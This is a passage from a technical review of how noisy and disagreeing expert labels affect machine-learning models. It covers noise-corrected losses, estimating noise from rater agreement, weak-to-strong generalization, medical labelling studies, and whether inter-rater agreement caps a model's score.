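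Differences between experts have a similar effect. Suppose one pathologist labels a certain kind of borderline slide as atypia 80% of the time and another does 20% of the time. If each labels half of these slides and the model's input doesn't include who labelled each one, the model will learn a rate of 50%, which matches neither pathologist's.

### Memorising random errors

Averaging works only if the model pools many similar cases. A large neural network has enough parameters to fit each training label individually, including the wrong ones. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce almost all the labels. The same year, Arpit and colleagues found that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many cases before they memorise the exceptions.

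The effect of memorising wrong labels is easier to see in a much simpler classifier. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, and every new case closely resembles many training cases that have the same true label. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training case will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as the annotators. One that takes a majority vote among the 15 most similar cases will be wrong about once in 30,000 cases. A network that has memorised its training set can behave like the first classifier on some cases, although it usually does better.

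More recent theory describes when memorising does harm. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small neural network that learns from the labels of a simpler one, so the wrong labels reflect the simpler network's limits rather than chance. When data are scarce, the learner fits the wrong labels too, and depending on the amount of data, it may still do well on new cases (benign overfitting) or do badly. When data are plentiful, the learner corrects many of the wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the gain.

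The usual precaution is *early stopping*, or ending training when accuracy on held-out cases stops improving. The labels on those cases are usually noisy too. This does not matter much if the errors are random and occur at the same rate *a* in both classes, because accuracy against the noisy labels is then (1 − 2a) × true accuracy + a, so both accuracies peak at the same time. If the errors follow a pattern, accuracy against the noisy labels can keep rising while the model learns the experts' mistakes.

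### Correcting for known noise

If the developers know a and b, they can build the correction into training. Training minimises a *loss*, a penalty for each prediction that is larger the further the prediction is from the label. Natarajan and colleagues replace this penalty with one that has the right average value. Write L₊ for the penalty if the true label is "malignant" and L₋ for the penalty if it is "benign". The corrected penalties are:

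- for a case labelled "malignant": [(1 − a)L₊ − bL₋] / (1 − a − b)
- for a case labelled "benign": [(1 − b)L₋ − aL₊] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the model gives a malignant nodule an 80% chance of being malignant. Under the standard logarithmic loss, L₊ is 0.223 and L₋ is 1.609. If the radiologist labels 5% of benign nodules "malignant" and 30% of malignant nodules "benign", the corrected penalty is −0.417 for a "malignant" label and 1.716 for a "benign" one. The radiologist will label this nodule "malignant" 70% of the time and "benign" 30% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.7 × (−0.417) + 0.3 × 1.716 = 0.223, the same as the uncorrected penalty for the true label.

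This method is called *backward correction*. *Forward correction* adjusts the prediction instead of the penalty. The model's 80% becomes 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 57%, the chance that a radiologist would label the nodule "malignant", and the loss compares this with the radiologist's label. Both methods extend to more than two classes by using the full table of error rates, or *noise matrix*. A third method, from Natarajan and colleagues, keeps the ordinary loss but gives more weight to the label that experts tend to miss. With the same rates, "malignant" labels would have a weight of 0.625 and "benign" labels 0.375. On an artificial dataset, their methods achieved over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

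A correction can't restore the information that the noise destroyed. Dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies the random variation in the penalties, by a factor of five when both rates are 40%. The correction also requires accurate rates. If the developers use the 0.375 cut-off but radiologists actually miss only 10% of malignant nodules, the model will flag any nodule with more than a 38% chance of being malignant.

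Natarajan and colleagues suggest that developers who don't know the noise rates can tune the correction by *cross-validation*, trying several settings and keeping the one that does best on held-out cases. At least some of the held-out labels must be clean, because the uncorrected model scores best when measured against labels as noisy as the training labels.

### Estimating the noise from agreement

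A project with no true labels may still have several experts' labels for the same cases. Bucarelli, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Inter-rater Agreement for Classification in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, use these to estimate the noise matrix. Let T be the noise matrix, D a diagonal matrix of the true class frequencies, and M the table of how often two annotators give each pair of labels. If the annotators make errors independently and have the same noise matrix, then

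M = TᵀDT

The researchers observe M, assume that they know D and solve for T.

For example, two radiologists might label a set of nodules, half of them malignant, and agree on 82% of them. Dividing M by the class frequency of one half gives a table with 0.82 on the diagonal and 0.18 elsewhere. Under the method's assumptions, this table is T multiplied by itself, so T is its matrix square root, with 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. Each radiologist is therefore wrong 10% of the time. This reverses the calculation in the first section, where raters with 90% accuracy agreed on 82% of cases.

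When a project has only Cohen's kappa, the method offers a shortcut. For C equally common classes and symmetric noise, the error rate is

(1 − 1/C)(1 − √κ)

For the two radiologists, kappa is 0.64 and the formula gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), or 10% again.

The assumptions are strict, and expert panels will often break them:

- *Every annotator has the same noise matrix.* A chest specialist and a general radiologist probably do not.
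- *The noise matrix is symmetric.* With two classes, this means equal rates of false alarms and misses, so the method cannot detect the lopsided errors that shift the threshold.
- *Annotators are right more than half the time on every class.* Without this, 82% agreement would fit radiologists who are right 10% of the time as well as it fits those who are right 90% of the time.
- *Any classes that annotators confuse are equally common.* A two-class screening dataset with 5% cancers does not qualify.
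- *Errors are independent once the true label is fixed.* Shared errors make the estimate too low. In the earlier example where half of each radiologist's errors fell on the same cases, agreement rose to 90%, and the method would put the error rate at 5.3% when it is really 10%.

Once they have T, Bucarelli and colleagues can use it in a corrected loss or combine it with the annotators' answers to calculate a *soft label*, a probability for each possible answer. If the two classes are equally common and annotators are wrong 10% of the time, two votes for "malignant" and one for "benign" give a 90% probability of malignancy, whereas the vote share is 67%.

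Their main real-world test used CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs in which three crowd workers assigned each image to one of ten categories. A pretrained network reached 79.4% accuracy with these soft labels, 76.2% with vote shares and 74.0% with majority votes. A follow-up paper, *When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, 2026), repeated the comparison and found a much smaller benefit, with 74.1% for the soft labels and 73.6% for majority votes. It also tested the method on tweets by members of parliament in three languages, where the soft labels scored 0.7 to 2.3 points higher. Those differences are well within the variation between runs.

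The clearest gain in the follow-up was on photographs of recyclable waste, where accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.6%. The researchers had generated the annotators' errors for these photographs from a fixed noise matrix. The matrix was not symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. But errors generated this way are independent of one another, which human experts' errors may not be. The follow-up also sketches a version that estimates a separate matrix for each annotator, though each must still be symmetric.

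### Models of expert judges

Psychologists have found that a model can be more accurate than the expert it imitates. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used judgements from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only the patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg could check their ratings against diagnoses from hospitals and clinics, which had classified every patient as either psychotic or neurotic.

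For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from 11 questionnaire scores, without using the real diagnoses. He then compared both the formula's ratings and the psychologist's own ratings with the diagnoses. The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | Psychologist | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
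| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The best possible linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, correlated 0.46 with them. The typical model beat the typical psychologist in five of the seven groups of patients, and models built on a small set of cases generally kept their advantage on new cases.

Goldberg's explanation is that people "have their days" and formulas do not. The model applies the psychologist's usual weights every time, so its ratings contain no occasion noise. The model also loses something, because a linear formula can't reproduce any valid rule that depends on combinations of scores. He expressed the balance as

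model's advantage = G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ is how well the formula predicts the psychologist's ratings, Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and G is how closely the two formulas' predictions agree. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors, so it measures the psychologist's valid non-linear insight. For the typical psychologist, the first term is about 0.07 and the second about 0.05, which leaves a small net gain.

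For the average of all 29 psychologists, the first term falls to about 0.04 and the second stays at about 0.05, so the model does slightly worse. Averaging had already removed most of the lapses, leaving the model little to correct. A developer who can afford many experts per case should expect less of this benefit than one who has a single label per case.

Robyn Dawes reported a similar result in 1971 for graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, and a linear model of the committee's ratings correlated at 0.25.

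*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) is a meta-analysis of 249 judgement tasks from about five decades of research. In the working-paper version, which had 259 tasks, linear models beat the judges on average in every category of study. Their advantage was larger when judges were inconsistent and the outcome was predictable, and smaller when judges were experienced or had to work out the relevant facts themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. Radiologists and pathologists are experienced and have to find the relevant features in an image, so a linear model may improve on them less than on Goldberg's psychologists. The meta-analysis also estimated the advantage from the same data used to fit the models, and Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can really test it.

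### Weak-to-strong generalization

Goldberg's formulas started with no information about psychiatry, whereas a modern language model has already learned a great deal from *pretraining* on large amounts of text. This gives the model another way to outperform its teacher. If it already represents the right concept, imperfect labels may be enough to identify which concept the teacher means.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They were interested in how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. They first trained a small "weak" model on true labels and had it label new cases. They then trained a larger "strong" model on the weak model's labels, and another copy of the strong model on true labels to show what it could achieve. Their main measure is the *performance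 gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

In an image-recognition test, the teacher model scored 56.6%. A student model scored 64.2% when trained on the teacher's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. The teacher's labels therefore gave the student 7.6 of the 18.3 points it could have gained over the teacher, or 42%.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language datasets, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the figure ranged from near zero with the weakest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

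The students must also have copied some of their teachers' mistakes, because they agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any case twice, so it must have been learning the teacher's pattern of errors rather than memorising individual cases. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on the true labels was highest recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than using the teacher's labels to decide when to stop.

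Burns and colleagues got better results by adding a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A standard loss designed to resist label noise did not help, which is unsurprising because the teacher's errors depended on the case.

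### Random and systematic errors in the teacher

Burns and colleagues also tested directly whether the type of error matters. They used a set of science questions and linear classifiers built on a language model's internal features. Each teacher could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any teacher's answers exactly. In this case the student did hardly better than its teacher.

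Next, they randomly flipped enough of the true labels to match the teachers' accuracy. The student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves. Finally, they added random flips to one teacher's labels, and the student was about as accurate as that teacher had been without the flips. It had learned the teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones.

A further experiment on the language datasets compared several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places, and the results varied widely. Students quickly learned the pattern when the errors all fell on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

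The most extreme test added the teacher's answer to the question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct". Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The confidence term raised this only to about 5%. Something similar could happen to a medical model if its input included a referring doctor's suspected diagnosis and the radiologists who labelled the scans had tended to defer to it.

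These experiments support the distinction between random and shared error, but none of them used human experts as teachers. Burns and colleagues also point out that their student models were pretrained on text written by people, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. If published experts share a mistake, a student could learn that mistake in pretraining, before it is trained on any labels.

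### Which errors a student inherits

Researchers have since worked out conditions for a student to beat its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives one result in the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The *misfit* is how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that depends on how the student departs from the teacher. If the teacher's error is 10, the misfit is 4, and ε is 1, then the student's error is at most 7. A student that disagreed at random would have a large ε and no guaranteed gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher has to be reasonably accurate, with confidence that matches how often it is right, and that the student must not train for too long.

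It is less clear why the student departs from the teacher in useful ways. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors.

In simplified networks, a student model can be much more accurate than the teacher that labelled its training data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that as data accumulate, the student's error can fall at the best possible rate even if the teacher's error does not fall. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find conditions in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* under which the student's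 error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so that halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. Under other conditions they find smaller gains or none. Both results are for networks in which most of the connections are random and fixed, and the teachers are trained models rather than human experts, so they don't predict how much a model will improve on a panel of pathologists.

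The most directly relevant result on expert labels is in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), which includes domain experts among the teachers it considers. Li and Cai study linear students and use squared error. In the simplest version of the result, the student's error is the error it would have even with true labels, plus the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent. The rest of the teacher's error does not affect the student.

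Suppose a model uses only the size and outline of a nodule. Radiologist A has a squared error of 9, of which 8 comes from scanner marks unrelated to size or outline. Radiologist B has a squared error of 4, all of it from overestimating the risk of large nodules. B is more accurate, but the model learns an error of 4 from B's labels and only 1 from A's. In an example from Li and Cai, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, yet the student model's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

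A developer can't identify the better teacher by comparing the experts' labels, because the comparison doesn't reveal shared errors. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the cases and labels look identical but the best weighting of the teachers differs. No method could choose correctly in both without some true labels. The number of true labels required depends mainly on how many teachers there are and how close they are in value, not on how complex the student is. For a panel of five experts, a modest set of biopsy-confirmed cases might be enough.

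## Experiments with models trained on experts' labels

Much of the evidence comes from simulated errors or from small models used in place of human teachers. Few researchers have trained models on labels from a sizeable panel of specialists and measured how much the specialists' disagreement affected the models. Sylolypavan and colleagues did this with the 11 Glasgow consultants from the first section, who graded 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (unstable). They advise developers to check how predictable each expert is before taking a vote, but their test was badly suited to judging a vote. Other researchers have varied the quality of the labels and measured the trained model, finding gains that range from nothing to several points of accuracy.

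### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Each record held six numbers from one hour of a patient's stay: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen concentration in the air the patient breathed, the oxygen level in the blood, the average blood pressure and the heart rate. The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, for each consultant.

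They first measured each consultant's *learnability*, meaning how well a model trained on one expert's labels reproduces that expert's labels on held-out cases. They split the 60 records into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The micro-averaged F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. This measure equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label, so the best model matched 77% of its consultant's grades.

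The models had learned different rules. For grade A, consultant 4's model relied most on the noradrenaline dose and consultant 2's on the oxygen concentration.

The 2,600 outside records came from a hospital in Bern. Half ended in the patient's discharge and half in death. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48, so at least one pair agreed no more often than expected by chance. Other learning algorithms gave similar results.

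Consultants 2 and 8 show how this happens. Both were among the easiest to predict, but consultant 2 gave grade E, the most severe, to six of the 60 patients and consultant 8 gave it to one. Consultant 8's model therefore had only one example of grade E to learn from. Half of the Bern patients were about to die, but this model gave grade E to only 1.5% of the Bern records, compared with 11.2% for consultant 2's model.

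The models seemed to agree more about patients who died (Fleiss's kappa 0.267) than about those who were discharged (0.174). But kappa can also be low because the cases are similar, so the gap may only mean that the patients who died were a more varied group. Sylolypavan and colleagues also warn that the consultants used grade E too rarely to support firm conclusions about deaths.

### The vote and the scoring rule

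The researchers then trained one model on the majority grade of all 11 consultants, and another on the majority grade of only those with a learnability above 0.7. On the Bern records, the first model scored 0.254 and the second scored 0.438, higher than almost all the models trained on one consultant's grades. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that standard voting leads to poor models, and that developers should exclude experts whose labels are hard to learn before taking a vote.

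Both scores are below the 0.50 that a model would get by always answering A, because half the records ended in discharge.

Under the scoring rule, only A also counted as correct for patients who were discharged and only E for those who died, but voting tends to produce the grades in between. If four consultants give a stable patient an A, five give a B and two give a C, the majority grade is B. That scores nothing, even though B is a sensible grade for a patient who is nearly ready for discharge. A consultant picked at random would have been right 36% of the time.

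The selective vote probably benefited from including the models that were best at identifying discharges, an advantage that has little to do with learnability. The paper names consultants 2, 4 and 8 as highly learnable, and the models of consultants 2 and 4 correctly identified more discharges than any others. If those three made up the selected panel, the models of consultants 2 and 4 could outvote consultant 8's whenever they both chose A.

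A second test in the same paper supports this explanation. It followed 1,064 patients over the five hours before they left or died. The researchers converted each model's hourly grades to numbers from 1 to 5 and averaged them, with more weight on the later hours. They scored the averages by two rules:

- Under the "extreme" rule, only an average of exactly 1 counted as a prediction of discharge, and only an average above 4 counted as a prediction of death.
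- Under the "neutral" rule, anything up to 3 counted as discharge and anything from 4 upwards counted as death.

A patient with the grades B, B, A, A, A averages 1.2. If that patient later left, the prediction counts as wrong under the extreme rule and right under the neutral one. Every consultant's model did better under the neutral rule, and under that rule the selective vote did only slightly better than the full vote.

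Learnability is also hard to measure on 60 records. A score of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the threshold can't reliably separate a consultant at 0.65 from one at 0.75. Some experts are also easy to predict simply because they give most patients the same grade. If a consultant gives 45 of the 60 patients an A, a model that always answers A matches 75% of the grades.

Voting helped in *DECODE* (2026), where three experts classified how well automatic explanations described features inside a neural network, and software extended each expert's hand-made labels to the remaining features. On 233 features with reference labels, pairs of experts had macro-F1 scores, which weight every category equally, of 0.50 to 0.54, and all three together scored 0.62. Every combination scored higher than any expert alone. The experts differed mainly in strictness, and a vote among three can overrule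 one unusually strict or lenient judge. One of the researchers decided the reference labels with help from a language model, so the scores measure agreement with another careful judge rather than with independently verified answers.

### The search for a "super expert"

Sylolypavan and colleagues also asked whether a project could rely on one outstanding consultant, whom they call a "super expert". They could not compare senior consultants with junior ones, because the grades were anonymous. Instead, they reasoned that if super experts existed, the models trained on the most learnable consultants' grades would also perform best on outside records.

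The correlation between learnability and outside performance was 0.51 on the single-hour records. On the five-hour records it was 0.64 under the extreme rule and −0.51 under the neutral rule. The researchers take these figures as evidence that super experts may not always exist in acute care.

With only 11 consultants, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.85, so it is consistent with anything from no relationship to a strong one. The change of sign is a more serious problem, because the most learnable consultants look better than average under one five-hour rule and worse under the other. The patients and the consultants' grades were the same under both rules, so only the cut-offs can explain the difference.

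Learnability is a poor measure of expertise. A consultant who graded every patient by noradrenaline dose alone would be very easy to learn but would misjudge patients whose problems didn't affect that dose, while an excellent consultant who weighed all six numbers in combination might be hard to learn from 60 examples. In *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection*, a model trained on one annotator's outlines of multiple sclerosis lesions agreed better with an expert consensus (median F1 0.667) than with that annotator's own labels (0.615). The model may have averaged out some of the annotator's lapses, as Goldberg's formulas did for psychologists, but a consensus may also contain fewer doubtful lesions and so be easier to match.

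The outcomes in the Bern data are also a poor test of expertise, because the consultants graded how ill a patient was at that moment and were not asked to predict the next hour. As Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge, many patients graded A stay longer than an hour, and many graded E on arrival survive the hour.

The study shows that the choice of expert can greatly change a model's behaviour, even when the experts work in the same hospital and label the same records. It can't show how much of the difference is stable, because no consultant graded the records twice. Two models trained on the same consultant's grades from different months might also have disagreed. It also can't show whether super experts exist, because that would require knowing which consultants judged patients most accurately.

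### Better labels for choosing a model

A developer can obtain more careful labels instead of selecting experts. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues did this at Google in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade on a five-step scale from photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists independently graded a test set of 1,813 usable images, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

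Discussion among the same three specialists changed 113 of their majority-vote grades, raising 97 of them. Before the discussion, the majority vote had missed 11.9% of the images with at least moderate disease. A separate panel of three ophthalmologists made similar mistakes. When their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus, it was most often because they had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease.

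Krause and colleagues report that a small set of adjudicated grades helped them improve their model substantially. The set contained 3,737 images, equal to 0.22% of the training data. They used it to choose settings such as image resolution and network design, not to train the model. About 1.67 million training images kept their ordinary grades.

For moderate or worse disease, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one. But the new model also had more training images, higher-resolution input and a newer design. Higher resolution alone raised the AUC to 0.960. The researchers did not tune a comparison model on ordinary grades, so we can't tell from their results how much the adjudication contributed. They list training on adjudicated grades as future work.

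Their most useful evidence comes from comparing image resolutions. When they tested for mild or worse disease, higher resolution improved the AUC by less than 1% measured against the specialists' majority vote, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the adjudicated grades. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less at the original resolution and about seven at the higher one. Detecting these lesions did not improve the model's score on images where the reference graders had missed them. A team with only majority grades might well have concluded that higher resolution was not worthwhile.

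Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, deliberately produced a similar effect. They compared two networks on everyday photographs and gave 40% of the test images wrong labels, with errors that depended on the image. The networks were 69.9% and 65.8% accurate against the correct labels but scored 45.9% and 46.5% against the noisy ones, so a developer would have picked the worse network. Relabelling 10% of the test images brought the two scores level, and relabelling 20% put the better network ahead by about half a percentage point. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels to an acceptable level before working on the training labels.

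### Better labels for training

Several large public collections of chest X-rays are obvious candidates for relabelling because software extracted their labels from written reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels on 120 images from two of these collections. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than half of the labels for pneumonia, collapsed lung and lung cancer in one collection, and fewer than 40% in the other.

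Bernhardt and colleagues looked for the cheapest way to repair such labels. They used 26,684 chest X-rays on which radiologists had already reviewed the original labels, and treated the radiologists' answers as correct. About 12.6% of the labels in their noisy version were wrong, including some errors that they had added themselves. Their method trains a model on the noisy labels and ranks the cases by

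priority = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy is high when the model strongly disagrees with the given label. The entropy is high when the model is unsure, which suggests a difficult case that would use up many expert opinions. If an X-ray has the label "clear" and the model gives it a 95% chance of showing disease, the priority is 3.00 − 0.20 = 2.80. If the model gives it a 60% chance, the priority is 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25. (The entropy made little difference on X-rays, so the researchers left it out of that simulation.)

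Experts then label the top-ranked case until one answer has a majority. Overturning a single wrong label takes at least two new ones, because the first only produces a tie. In simulations, relabelling in this order reached 90% correct labels with a third as many new annotations as relabelling X-rays in random order. Adding 4,000 annotations raised the share of correct labels from about 87% to 95%.

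The X-ray experiment measured the labels but did not report how much correcting them improved a diagnostic model. To measure that effect, Bernhardt and colleagues used 5,000 everyday photographs, 30% of them mislabelled, and relabelled about a third. An ordinary network improved from 64.1% to 70.9%, compared with 73.6% when trained on clean labels. A network pretrained on the images without labels improved from 78.7% to 80.3%, compared with 80.7% on clean labels. Without any relabelling, pretraining added 14.6 points, more than twice the 6.8 points that relabelling added to the ordinary network.

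Pretraining with bad labels can also be harmless. In *Good Enough?*, Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2025) studied *segmentation*, in which a model outlines organs on a scan. They note that outlining one large collection by hand would take a radiologist over 12,000 hours. In four collections of 100 to 5,200 abdominal scans, they replaced the original outlines with those of seven existing models. They measured quality by the *Dice score*, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size, so 100% is a perfect match.

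When Jaus and colleagues tested the resulting models directly, better labels clearly helped, but the benefit shrank as the labels approached perfection, and it levelled off early on the largest collection. When they gave each model further training on a separate set of cleanly labelled scans, the quality of the original labels no longer seemed to matter. Even a labelling model whose labels had a Dice score of 39% on the largest collection proved useful for pretraining. However, these label errors came from models. Radiologists on a panel might share mistakes, which would also appear in the clean labels if the same panel produced them.

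Several smaller comparisons point to what kind of repair helps:

- *Adding missed cases.* For *Learning precise segmentation of neurofibrillary tangles from rapid manual point annotations*, an expert reviewed every supposed false alarm of a model trained on a trainee's labels. The tangles are protein deposits in brain tissue. The expert found 280 real ones that the trainee had missed, about 19% more labels, and the retrained model improved by about 8%. This review could not find tangles that both the trainee and the model had missed.
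- *Correcting machine labels.* *Taurus* (2026) used labels from a system built on a language model to train models on scans of the aorta, the body's main artery. Reviewing the labels first helped on one dataset and made no difference on another, where 13 of the 78 training labels had the wrong orientation and the editing tools could not fix them.
- *Choosing the safest labels.* For *OpenBrain* (2026), an automatic check ranked machine-made brain outlines by risk. With 1,000 training cases, low-risk labels worked better than randomly chosen ones. The low-risk cases also came from a different mix of sources, which may explain part of the gain.
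- *Removing bad labels.* The researchers behind *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields* (2025) trained models on either all their annotations or only those that had passed a manual review. The reviewed subset gave better results in nearly every comparison, although it was smaller.

The table compares the gains where the sources give figures. The measures differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

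| Study | Change in the training labels | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bernhardt and colleagues, ordinary network | Relabelled a third of the images | Accuracy 64.1% → 70.9% |
| Bernhardt and colleagues, pretrained network | Relabelled a third of the images | Accuracy 78.7% → 80.3% |
| Neurofibrillary tangles | Added 19% more labels | F1 0.49 → about 0.53 |
| *Taurus*, first dataset | Reviewed the machine labels | Median Dice gain of 7.5 points |
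| *Taurus*, first dataset | Replaced reviewed labels with human ones | Dice 69.9% → 97.5% |
| *Taurus*, second dataset | Reviewed the machine labels | No gain |
| *OpenBrain* | Chose low-risk labels over random ones | Dice gain of 3.2 to 3.7 points |

The largest gain came from replacing very poor labels, and the smallest positive one came from a pretrained network with little performance left to recover. None of these experiments compared ordinary labels from a panel of specialists with adjudicated labels for the same training cases, the comparison a hospital would most want.

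More readers may help even when they supply something other than labels. *GazeRIB* (2026) recorded where radiologists looked on chest X-rays and trained models on the images with everything else blacked out. Gaze data from one radiologist gave no measurable improvement, while pooling data from eight raised F1 by roughly 5 to 10 points. But the eight readers also produced the most training images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having different readers from the effect of having more data.

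### Which patients bear the mistakes

These scores are averages, but a patient may want to know about their own prediction. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, studied this with five clinical datasets of about 3,500 to 63,000 patients. They treated the existing labels as true and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones to negative. They trained models on the changed labels, either ignoring the noise or using the correction by Natarajan and colleagues from the previous section.

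They call a prediction *regretful* when checking it against the recorded label makes a correct prediction look wrong or a wrong one look correct. The table shows results for a dataset for predicting deaths, with 40% of the positive labels changed. It converts the paper's percentages into numbers per 1,000 patients.

| Prediction | Model that ignores the noise | Model that corrects for it |
|---|---|---|
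| Looks right and is right | 598 | 651 |
| Looks right but is wrong | 125 | 40 |
| Looks wrong but is right | 70 | 155 |
| Looks wrong and is wrong | 207 | 154 |

The correction cut the number of wrong predictions from 332 to 194, but both models made 195 regretful predictions (the sum of the two middle rows). The totals must be equal because, with only two possible answers, a wrong label always reverses whether a prediction is counted as correct, whatever the model predicts. No training method can reduce this number without changing the labels. The correction shifted most of these cases to the less dangerous kind, in which a correct prediction looks like an error.

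Nagaraj and colleagues call the dangerous kind of error *overreliance* and report that it affects up to 23.4% of cases in a lung cancer dataset. They define it as a share of all cases, but their figures are consistent only if it is a share of the predictions that look right. On that reading, it affects up to about 16% of all patients.

They also describe the noise as a "lottery of mistakes", because many more patients risk a wrong label than receive one. In the dataset for predicting deaths, changing 5% of the positive labels made only 2.2% of all labels wrong. But 52% of patients then had a negative label, and each of them had about a 4% chance that it was wrong. When 40% of the positive labels were changed, that chance was 28%.

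To find the patients most at risk, Nagaraj and colleagues use the known error rate to generate many plausible versions of the true labels, and train a new model on each. A patient's *ambiguity* is the share of these models whose prediction for that patient differs from the label in the version they were trained on. On one dataset with 40% noise, dropping the most ambiguous fifth of the training cases reduced test error by 14.9% compared with a baseline method. A hospital could also use a related score to send uncertain cases to a doctor.

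The method needs the right error rate, and the main experiments spread the errors at random among positive patients. Experts' errors are less evenly spread. In the breast biopsy study by Elmore and colleagues, a woman with atypia was far more likely to get a disputed diagnosis than a woman with invasive cancer. Errors that experts share are a bigger problem, because the affected patients may never look ambiguous. If radiologists wrongly believe that smooth nodules are harmless, and the method assumes that they miss all malignant nodules at the same rate, then in most of the plausible versions, smooth malignant nodules will still be labelled benign. The retrained models will reproduce those labels, so patients with smooth cancers will get a low ambiguity score.

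## Whether expert agreement sets a ceiling on a model's score

When a model agrees with experts about as often as the experts agree with each other, its developers often conclude that it can't improve. They reason that if two pathologists give the same diagnosis on 75% of slides, a model can't be expected to match them on 85%.

A model can match experts more often than they match each other, and it can be more accurate than any of them, so expert agreement does not generally set a ceiling on a model's score. There is a ceiling, but it is usually higher than the experts' agreement, and it often limits only the model's test score, not how often the model is right.

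### The claim and the counterexamples

Boguslav and Cohen's *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017) collects six explicit statements, from research on language processing, of the claim that agreement between annotators sets a ceiling on a model's score. One is that average agreement figures "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". In another, Resnik and Lin write more cautiously that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". None of the quoted papers cites a source for the claim. Boguslav and Cohen could not find one, and neither could a professional literature search service.

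Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between their annotators. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, identifying heart attacks in health records and detecting deception in recordings of real trials. For these systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.84. Boguslav and Cohen were looking for counterexamples to the claim that agreement sets a ceiling, so their results don't show how common such systems are. Across all the systems they examined, scores tended to be higher where agreement was higher (a rank correlation of 0.51). Agreement therefore helps to predict a model's score even though it doesn't limit it, which may be why the claim seems plausible.

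Some of the scores in these comparisons are not directly comparable. Most of the papers compare a system's F1 score with the annotators' kappa, and the two measures are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. The reference labels may also be adjudicated, in which case they contain fewer lapses than a single annotator's labels. In a competition on clinical notes from the Mayo Clinic, many systems matched or exceeded the agreement between two annotators, but only a few exceeded the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator.

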